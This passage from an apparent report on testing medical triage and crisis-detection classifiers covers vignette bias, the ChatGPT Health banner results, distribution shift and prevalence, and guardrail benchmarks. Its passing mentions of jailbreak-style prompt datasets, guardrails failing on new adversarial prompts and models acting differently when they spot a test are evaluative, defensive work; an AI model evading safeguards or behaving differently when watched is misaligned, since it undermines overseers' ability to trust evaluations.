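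Having only two emergencies seriously limits what the results can show about safety. The language models' accuracy on emergencies appears to fall from 67% to 50%, but the second figure comes from just ten answers, with five models each answering two posts. Emergencies are rare among the people who ask such questions, so a small representative sample will contain few of them. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* makes the same point about random samples of real cases, which may include many similar common complaints and leave out rare, critical ones. A developer who tests a suicide-risk classifier on a small random sample of real messages would learn about its false alarms but almost nothing about its misses.

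The posts were also more heavily filtered than the phrase "patients' own words" suggests. After removing posts of more than 1,000 characters, the researchers reviewed 526 and excluded 423, for example because a post gave too little detail or the writer had already seen a doctor. A classifier also has to label messages from chatbot users who write too little or far too much.

Rankings changed as well as averages. On a score that adjusts for the difficulty of the cases each app answered, Drugs.com came first of the twelve apps on the textbook vignettes and joint seventh on the posts. Symptomate rose from joint eleventh to joint third. Among the language models, Llama 2 went from last to second and Claude 2 from third to last, while GPT-4 stayed first. The changes among the apps are a good reason not to choose a product based on textbook cases alone. The language models' ranks are much less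 informative, because their accuracy on the posts had a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, or about one case in 45.

Kopka and Feufel also tried to shorten the set of posts by keeping the cases that best predicted overall performance. This worked for members of the public and for symptom checkers, but not for language models. Nine of the posts were not solved by any of the five models, and the researchers found a positive item-total correlation for only six posts in the set.

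In their 2026 framework, Kopka and Feufel recommend removing cases with zero or negative correlations. They also allow evaluators to drop cases that no system solves, unless the case is plausible and doctors can solve it. This exception matters for safety classifiers because a kind of suicidal message that every classifier misses may be the most important case in the test, even though it can't help rank them. Kopka and Feufel treat even a refined set of vignettes as a preliminary screen, to be followed by studies with users and then clinical trials with patients.

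### Giving the case to a person who must explain it

Both the textbook vignettes and the posts give the system a complete message. In a chat, the user decides what to mention and when. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, an evaluation that used vignettes, warned that patients might describe their complaints less reliably and more ambiguously than researchers do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK, shows how large the effect can be.

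Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out, and revised them until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Most did this for two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

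The researchers also gave each scenario and the questions directly to the models, 60 times per model.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
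| Participant chose it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of trials when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. To find out why, the researchers examined 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Some focused on a single term in a message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told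 one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also lost information after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones, which made up 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers. Many participants left out a relevant condition that the model mentioned.

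If a user never mentions a crucial fact, a safety classifier reading the chat lacks it just as the chatbot does. The fall from 95% to 69% is therefore the more relevant loss for a classifier, but it does not estimate how much the classifier's sensitivity would drop. When testing the models alone, the researchers asked directly for relevant conditions, whereas participants asked whatever they liked, including narrow questions such as whether stress could be the cause. Some of the fall may be due to the questions rather than to missing symptoms. The later loss has no counterpart in a classifier, though a user may ignore the helpline banner that a correct flag brings up.

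### Simulated users as a substitute

Bean and colleagues tested whether a language model playing the patient could replace human participants, running 300 simulated conversations with the same ten scenarios and three chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with under 34.5% for the human participants who used the chatbots. They chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases, compared with about 43% for the humans.

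A test that is too easy could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard, but this one did so poorly. For each chatbot, the researchers fitted a line predicting human accuracy on a scenario from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference in simulated accuracy between scenarios went with a ten-point difference in human accuracy. The slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the course of action. For relevant conditions they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation was not useful for predicting which scenarios people would find hard. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, these estimates are imprecise and a weak relationship remains possible, but all six are clearly below 1.

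The simulated patients were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, they chose the correct course of action either all ten times or never, while human participants given the same scenario varied far more. More simulations of this kind would make the average more precise but would not add the missing variety.

Exam questions were no better at predicting how users would do. The researchers picked 236 questions covering the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its human users got that scenario right.

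The participants acted out scripted scenarios. None of them was ill or felt the fear or urgency of a real emergency, and most of the conditions were common ones. A real patient might try harder to explain a frightening symptom, or might be too distressed to explain it well, so we can't tell whether the gap would be larger or smaller in practice. Even so, many participants left out important facts that the scenario had just given them, and a real patient would also have to work out which facts are important.

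The models are also old. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and AI companies have since released several generations of better models. A newer chatbot may ask more of the follow-up questions that would have drawn out the missing symptoms, but a classifier that reads only what the user types wouldn't benefit unless the user answered before it had to decide. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to current systems, but the method is still good because it tests the same model on the same cases with and without a human user.

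### Hospital records and real patient messages

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) used real patients' records to test language models on 2,400 cases in a simulated hospital setting. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the models had trouble with diagnosis, following guidelines and interpreting laboratory results. Their performance also depended on how much information they received and in what order. Vignettes that present the facts once, in one order, cannot reveal this sensitivity, which could also affect a safety classifier's performance on long conversations.

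Some of the difficulty comes from having to gather information, even without a real patient. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* turned neurosurgery exam questions into conversations using CRAFT-MD, a framework for testing medical models through dialogue. The models diagnosed less accurately when they had to ask for the facts instead of reading them in a vignette. So if a model does worse with real patients than on vignettes, the cause may be having to gather facts through conversation rather than the patients' language. A comparison that changes both at once can't separate their effects.

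Software can sometimes perform well on real text. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a language model that checks a chatbot's answers to patients' questions about surgery. The test used 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients at two Mayo Clinic sites, and physicians labelled the same exchanges. The model judged whether answers were correct with a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 90.2%. These are good results, and they were measured directly rather than inferred from invented cases. But the patients supplied more than eleven exchanges each on average, and one person's messages tend to resemble one another, so the test covers less variety than the total suggests. Recognising a wrong answer about surgery is also a different task from recognising a patient in danger.

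Tests on real patient data are still a minority. In the largest recent count, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help review 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found a similar share in one specialty, 45 of 187 studies (24%), and could not determine the source of the data in another 48.

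*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) and *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) still cite an older and much lower figure, from a review of 519 studies that found only 5% used real patient data. The share may have grown since then, but the reviews covered different studies and may have counted differently, so the two percentages don't establish a trend.

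Even the 23% overstates how often researchers test systems on what patients write, because "real patient data" often means health records. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), for example, defines its category of real-world hospital data by sources such as electronic records and patient charts. Clinicians write most of the text in these records after questioning the patient, choosing the facts that matter and putting them into medical language. A classifier that will screen hospital notes should be tested on such notes, but good results on them are only weak evidence of how it will handle a patient's own message.

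## How the format of a test changes its result: the ChatGPT Health dispute

The way a test makes the system answer can also change the result, even when the patient's story stays the same. One example is the dispute over ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested how urgently it told people to seek care. In 52% of the cases that clinicians considered emergencies, it did not send users to the emergency room (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Other researchers then gave the same emergencies to other models and got miss rates from 17% to 50%, depending on the format.

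### Where the 52% comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions by changing the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Team members entered all 960 messages on the product's website, each in a new conversation.

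The messages read more like a form than a patient's question. They listed the facts under headings and told the chatbot to use only that information. It had to give a short explanation, a confidence score and one letter: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency room now. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

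Three doctors set the reference labels, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.90. They accepted either of two neighbouring letters for half of the vignettes. The 52% covers only the four vignettes for which D was the sole correct answer. These were based on two illnesses, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). After a reviewer questioned the small number, the researchers also tested four textbook emergencies.

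| Emergency | Missed, with measurements | Missed, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The first two rows show 33 misses in 64 responses, or 52%. Adding the textbook emergencies lowers the rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's authors, described the results more usefully in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), saying that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies well but often misjudged how long a patient could wait in more complicated cases.

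The 960 responses also don't amount to 960 separate tests because, as a reviewer pointed out in the journal's peer review file, most of the variations hardly affected the answers. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, so the headline figure largely reflects one patient's case.

### The crisis banner

The part of the study most relevant to safety classifiers concerns a "Help is available" banner that links to the American suicide and crisis line. The platform shows it below the chatbot's reply, so some part of the product must detect when a conversation calls for it. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often the banner appeared for seven patients with suicidal thoughts, again in two versions with 16 variants each.

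| Patient | Banner shown, with measurements | Banner shown, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Has thought of an overdose | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| New parent, fleeting thought of taking pills | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after losing a job | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Antidepressant has stopped working | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
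| Suicidal thoughts when drunk | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Worsening depression, wishes not to wake up | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses (18%), and 10 of the 14 vignettes never triggered it. It arguably should have appeared every time. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, a supplement to the study, quotes a suicide-assessment guide that recommends giving crisis numbers even to patients at low risk.

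Adding measurements to the message had opposite effects on the banner for two patients. The first patient in the table is a 27-year-old who has repeatedly thought about taking an overdose but does not want to die. The banner had appeared every time for this patient, but it never appeared when the message included normal vital signs and blood tests. For the patient whose antidepressant had stopped working, similar measurements made the banner appear more often. A normal thyroid test doesn't show whether someone needs a helpline, so a classifier that worked well would have ignored it in both cases.

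Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe the pattern as inverted, with the banner appearing more readily for lower-risk patients, who had not thought of a method. The study is weak evidence for this and much better evidence that the banner was erratic. By the labels in their table of results, the banner appeared in 17% of responses for patients with a method in mind and 20% for the others. The supplement, unlike the table, classes the patient who drinks as having a method. Moving that patient changes the figures to 13% and 26%, but nearly all the banners in the second group come from the patient whose antidepressant had stopped working.

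Requiring a letter as the answer is less of a problem for this result, because the researchers recorded what the product did. They still sent it a form with instructions to answer by letter, which few people in distress would write. The 18% therefore doesn't measure how often real users with suicidal thoughts see the banner. Every patient in the test had such thoughts, so the test also provides no evidence about false alarms.

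### Letters against free text

OpenAI objected to the study's method. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera published a paper arguing that the test's format, not the models' ability, had caused the failures. The October version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), narrows that claim and includes a second study whose main result was in the opposite direction.

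The original study used 17 scenarios that language models had written under a doctor's direction. Five models answered the scenarios in a format like Ramaswamy's, and then answered them again when they were presented as ordinary messages from patients, with no restriction on the answer. Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers into triage levels. Accuracy was 63.6% in the restricted format and 70.1% in the free one.

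The difference was far larger in a follow-up test on one asthma scenario, with 25 runs for each model in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency room in 16% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in every run when they could answer in their own words. Two Claude models recommended it in every run in both formats.

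This shows that a letter format can produce failures, but not that it produced the ones Ramaswamy and colleagues found. On their asthma vignette without measurements, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in all 16 variants of the original prompt, which included the letter format. When the critics rewrote that prompt in more natural language and let the model answer freely, it recommended a less urgent level of care in all four runs.

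For the second study, the critics tested six models on all 60 original vignettes. They rewrote each vignette as a patient's message with the same facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. They could then change the wording and the type of answer separately.

| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Missed, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
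| Original form, without answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The most natural format now had the lowest accuracy and missed the most emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore say that their earlier claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage does not hold in general.

The free-text misses are less alarming than 50% sounds. The judges scored every one as C, one level too low. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often scored this advice as C. When the models had to answer the same message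 with only a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

The safety of the longer answer depends on what the patient does next, which happens after the test ends. By a keyword count, 60% of all the free-text answers recommended more urgent care only if something the model did not know turned out to be true, and 37% asked the patient a question. Scoring only the first reply treats these answers as final. But the models produced a new answer for each format, so part of the difference may come from changes in their advice rather than from scoring.

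### Why the effect has no fixed direction

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, gave the same vignettes to three smaller open models. With patients' messages, switching from letter answers to free text raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 10. Qwen3-8B's fell by 7 points, which could be chance. In a separate triage benchmark, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that structured prompts made one model 20.5% worse and another 15.4% better. Because the direction of the effect varied by model, no standard correction would work, as with doctors' vignettes.

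The study of open models also examined at what stage the format has its effect. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to tell emergencies from other cases using a language model's internal activity. The probe did this almost perfectly in both formats while the language model was processing the patient's story, but it did worse just before the language model chose a letter. This suggests that the language models represented the urgency equally well in both formats and that the format affected how they turned it into an answer, although the researchers don't rule out other differences.

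If this also holds for classifiers built from language models, the way a developer asks for the label could affect the result as much as the message does. A model that has to answer "safe" or "dangerous" may set a different threshold than the same model would if it gave a risk score or wrote an explanation first.

### Would real use be worse or better?

Ramaswamy and colleagues expected the product to perform no better in real use than in their test. In the revised manuscript, as quoted in the peer review file, they argue that the vignettes were complete, organised and clear, and that if the product missed half of the emergencies under these conditions, its performance with incomplete messages "is unlikely to be superior". Participants in Bean's experiment left out important symptoms when they talked to a chatbot, which gives this argument some support.

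In their own data, however, less information did not always lead to more misses. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 15 of 32 responses without measurements and 18 of 32 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. For patients who could safely stay at home, it recommended too much care in 95% of responses without measurements and 34% with them. In the critics' free-text test, by contrast, vignettes without measurements had about three times as many answers that were not urgent enough as those with them. In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that only a direct test on natural messages could settle the direction and size of the difference.

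The critics' test can't establish whether ChatGPT Health is safe either. Their rewritten messages sound more like real patients' messages, but each one still presents all the facts at once, and the patient never replies. Showing that a test is unrealistic gives readers less reason to believe its result, but it isn't evidence that the product is safe.

The two groups also disagree about the right answer for the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose D because raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and weak breathing-test results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. The doctor who audited the critics' study did not think the emergency room was the only defensible choice. One doctor's opinion doesn't overturn a label that three others based on guidelines, but the version without measurements keeps D as the answer even though it omits the readings that justified D. That version accounted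 for 15 of the 33 misses.

### Testing a model without its product

Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent their prompts to the models through developers' interfaces and did not test ChatGPT Health. According to Ramaswamy's study log, the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, while the critics used other models, including GPT-5.2 in their first study. A product can also add its own instructions, stored context and safety features to the model. The low miss rate in the critics' letter format is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT Health would have done well with a better test.

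The closest comparison uses the plain variant of each vignette, with no added comment from friends or obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies in this form, and the six models the critics tested missed the emergency in 17% of their combined answers to the same prompts. Four answers from ChatGPT Health are too few to show whether it was worse than the models.

Newer models do not remove the need to test the product. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses to respiratory questions. That rate is far lower than ChatGPT Health's on asthma, but the questions, scoring and system were all different.

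Testing the model alone would also not show whether the crisis banner appears, because the platform adds it. Testing the classifier alone may not be enough either, because a fault elsewhere in the product may stop the banner from appearing even when the classifier flags a message correctly.

### What a classifier test has to match

A developer should start designing a test from the input the classifier will receive in use, including any earlier messages. People paste blood results, essays and song lyrics into chatbots, so the test should include messages with and without such material. Both are needed because, based on the banner results, a test with just the symptom-only version of the overdose vignette would have given a perfect score, and a test with just the other version would have given zero.

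The test should then run on the system as deployed and record what it does. The developer should check whether a banner appears on the user's screen, or whether a reviewer receives the case if the product sends flagged conversations to staff. A language model's answer to a multiple-choice question about risk can't replace either check, and a model may also behave differently if it recognises an exam-style prompt as a test.

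Tests that use conversations also need a rule about timing. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before its advice is scored. The same method would work for a classifier that checks every message. The developer could record when the flag appears and whether that is early enough to help, instead of counting a miss when the first message raises no flag. But the script has to allow for different questions from the chatbot, because a user who is never asked about pills may never mention them.

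## Distribution shift between a test set and real traffic

Even when a developer tests the deployed system in the right format, the score can be misleading because the test messages differ from the ones users send. Researchers call this distribution shift. The test may differ from real traffic in which messages occur, how many of them are dangerous, or what counts as dangerous. A formula shows how each difference affects the score.

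### The error rate as a sum

Suppose we could list every message that users might send. Let p(x) be the share of real traffic that consists of message x, and let e(x) be the chance that the classifier labels x wrongly. The real error rate is

R = Σ p(x) · e(x)

where the sum runs over all messages. A message that makes up 2% of traffic and fools the classifier half the time adds one percentage point. The test's error rate is the same sum with q(x), the share of the test that consists of x, in place of p(x). The two sums must agree if the shares are the same, or if the classifier errs equally often on every message. Otherwise they agree only by luck.

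It helps to separate dangerous messages from harmless ones. If π is the prevalence of danger, then

R = π · (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) · (1 − specificity)

If the dangerous messages in a test are more explicit than real ones, the test gives the wrong sensitivity. If the dangerous and safe messages are each realistic but half of them are dangerous, unlike in real traffic, sensitivity and specificity are right, but the overall error rate and the positive predictive value are wrong. If the test uses a different definition of danger from the product, an output that is correct under one definition can be an error under the other, and reweighting the test messages to match real traffic can't fix that.

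The formula also shows why the overall error rate is a poor measure when dangerous messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. If that is right, a classifier that never flags anything would miss all of these messages and still have an error rate of only 0.05%.

### Reweighting the test cases

A developer who knows the real frequencies can correct for the wrong mix by multiplying each test result by p(x)/q(x), so that the test's own frequencies cancel out:

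Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · e(x) = Σ p(x) · e(x)

Individual messages rarely repeat, so the developer has to group them into kinds. In the test of Verily's filter, about 80 of the 900 simulated crisis messages were ambiguous, and all nine misses may have been among them. Suppose they were, and that 60% of real crisis messages are ambiguous, a figure invented for this example. The reweighted sensitivity is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 88.75%, or about 93%, compared with the original 99%, which makes the miss rate almost seven times as high for the same filter.

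Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because 80 messages now carry 60% of the weight. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 900 messages give about the same precision as 213 equally weighted ones.

The correction also requires knowing how often each kind of message occurs in real traffic, which is hard to measure. Someone has to read real conversations to learn how often people in crisis write ambiguously, and ambiguous messages are the easiest to overlook. OpenAI warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change. The correction works only if the test messages of each kind are as hard to classify as the real ones, and messages written for a test are often easier.

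Reweighting cannot correct for messages that the test never contains, because their q(x) is zero and there is no result to scale up. Suppose a fifth of real crises become apparent only over several messages, and the test has only single messages. A classifier that catches 99% of the other crises could have an overall sensitivity anywhere from 79%, if it misses all of the gradual ones, to 99%, if it catches them all, and only new test cases can narrow that range.

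### Prevalence and the value of a flag

Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, follows from the same quantities:

PPV = (sensitivity · π) / [sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)]

The table applies this to a million messages and a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both 99%.

| Prevalence | Dangerous messages | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
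|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 495 | 9,995 | 5% |

Of every hundred flags a reviewer checks, one would be a false alarm in the top row of the table and about 95 in the bottom row. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own measurements, comparing them to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

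At a prevalence of 0.05%, a classifier with 99% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99.95% for half of its flags to be correct. To support that specificity with 95% confidence, a test would need about 6,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. Verily's test had 900 harmless messages and seven false alarms. If Verily's filter kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a general chatbot with OpenAI's prevalence, about 6% of its flags would be correct, compared with 99.2% in the study.

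However, specificity probably wouldn't stay the same. Most messages to a general chatbot are about topics such as code, homework or recipes, which a crisis classifier should rarely flag. If the harmless half of a test consists mostly of near misses, such as sad messages from people who are not in danger, specificity may be much higher in real traffic than in the test. It may instead be lower if the developer didn't train the classifier on ordinary text. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, trained a detector of health advice in chatbots' answers. They added general text to the training data because most of the text a detector processes in use is irrelevant to its task, and they expected more false alarms without this step.

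Developers can roughly check how often a classifier raises false alarms on real traffic without reading any conversations. If it flags 1% of all messages and only 0.05% are dangerous, at least 95% of its flags must be wrong. Developers have no equally easy way to check how many dangerous messages it misses.

### When the label means something else

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, show that the share of conversations counted as being about mental health depends heavily on the definition. They used a language model to classify 620,699 real ChatGPT conversations. The share was 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, but 4.90%, about 23 times as high, when they counted any conversation that touched on mental health. Either definition could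 be reasonable, but a test that uses one provides little evidence about a product that uses the other.

Their classifier also illustrates the prevalence problem. On a random sample of 370 human-labelled conversations, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, but only 67% of its flags were correct. At that specificity, it wrongly flags about 5% of unrelated conversations. If the researchers used the same cut-off for their broad count, false alarms could account for most of the 4.90%.

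Definitions of "harmful" also differ among the public datasets that developers use to compare classifiers. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) tests a classifier on two English datasets. In one, a prompt counts as harmful if it is toxic or tries to get round a chatbot's safety rules; in the other, it counts if it falls into any risk category, including a borderline one called "needs caution". A classifier could score differently on the two just because its own definition of "harmful" is closer to one dataset's than the other's.

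### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Developers normally test a classifier on data held back from training. This doesn't prevent distribution shift if the training and test messages come from the same sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect of the sources using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Just under half of the prompts were malicious, meaning they asked for harmful content or tried to make an AI system disobey its instructions. The rest included ordinary questions and office emails.

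The classifiers were simple statistical models that took as input a language model's internal activity as it processed a prompt. Fomin first tested them in the ordinary way, splitting the prompts at random into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating this for each part, so every dataset contributed to both training and testing. For the stricter test, Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets, then trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

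The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common malicious prompts are, so it helps isolate the effect of different inputs.

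With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, AUC was 0.996 under the ordinary split and 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. Across four language models, the ordinary split inflated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Part of this inflation may come from how AUC was calculated, because the test that leaves out whole datasets pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

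The results for single datasets don't have this problem. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so accuracy on each could be compared with and without that dataset in the training data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
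| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the smallest gaps mean little, but sampling differences can't easily explain a gap of 15 or 25 points. False alarm rates also varied widely with the kind of harmless text, which a single specificity figure doesn't show. Classifiers tested on datasets left out of their training flagged 17% of the Enron company's emails and 0.4% of a collection of general questions.

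The classifiers had partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so identifying the source of a prompt from any of these would also reveal its label. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 86% to 97% of the time, depending on how Fomin represented the language model's activity. Fomin also found that, for 14 of the 50 features with the most influence on a more interpretable version of the classifier, that influence depended heavily on one particular dataset being in the training data. For instance, email formatting could serve as a sign that a prompt was harmless because the Enron emails were harmless.

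This doesn't fully explain the gap. AUC hardly changed when Fomin removed the 14 features, because other features compensated for them, and Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 caused the inflation. A gap of 12.5 points also appeared on datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, where knowing the source doesn't determine the label. Seven standard remedies, including giving some training prompts more weight, failed to close the gap.

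A developer who trains and tests a classifier on separate messages from the same language model is using an ordinary split and should expect an inflated score. Leaving a whole source out of training allows a better test. But most of Fomin's datasets were also assembled by researchers, and Fomin notes that the drop in real use could be larger or smaller. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the accuracy of one ready-made guardrail, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on prompts from public datasets to 33.8% on 145 new prompts, which may also have been harder.

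### Real prompts and partly synthetic ones

ToxicChat is one of the few public safety datasets of real chatbot traffic. It contains prompts that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, with human labels for toxicity and for attempts to get around the safety rules. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ran current classifiers on 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest, which mixes synthetic and human-written text, and 450 from XSTest, which researchers wrote by hand. The company partnered with NVIDIA, which makes some of the classifiers.

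The headline measure in this comparison is the average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. F1 depends on prevalence, and about 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 44% of the XSTest prompts are unsafe. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on both sets would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. The difference comes entirely from prevalence, but a reader who saw only the F1 scores could mistake it for worse performance on real users' prompts. Sensitivity and specificity, which Artificial Analysis also reports, are fairer to compare.

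The share of harmful prompts in ToxicChat depends on who prepares the test set. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* keeps only the 2,853 test prompts that people had labelled, of which 362 (13%) count as harmful.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing classifiers by AUC. It tests them on synthetic conversations made from templates, and then on a set that combines human-written attacks with 222 harmless chats from real use. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.996 on the synthetic conversations and 0.695 on the human ones. Qwen3Guard scored close to 1 on the synthetic conversations and 0.997 on the human ones. The synthetic test therefore gave a buyer no reason to prefer either classifier, although Qwen3Guard was far better on the human conversations.

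The same paper's own classifier, trained on synthetic conversations, caught only 21% of the human-written attacks at the threshold chosen on synthetic data. It raised false alarms on just 1.8% of the harmless chats, so the threshold was probably too high for human text.

These results don't yet show how well a classifier detects real danger. The harmless chats came from ordinary users but the attacks came from people trying to break a system, and a classifier might do well partly by telling the two sources apart. Qwen3Guard also did well here but poorly in Young's study, which suggests that success on one new test set is weak evidence of success on another. ToxicChat avoids mixing sources, but its users were trying out a demonstration in 2023, and probably few of them were looking for help in a crisis.

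### Why forum posts are not chatbot messages

Researchers often test for mental-health crises with posts from public forums, where people describe real suffering in their own words. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* found that 62 of the 73 queries about suicidal thoughts in its health benchmarks came from a dataset of forum posts. Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) built *CRADLE BENCH*, a more specialised test, from Reddit posts about suicide, self-harm, rape, domestic violence, sexual harassment and child abuse. Four mental-health professionals labelled 600 test posts, noting whether each crisis was ongoing or past.

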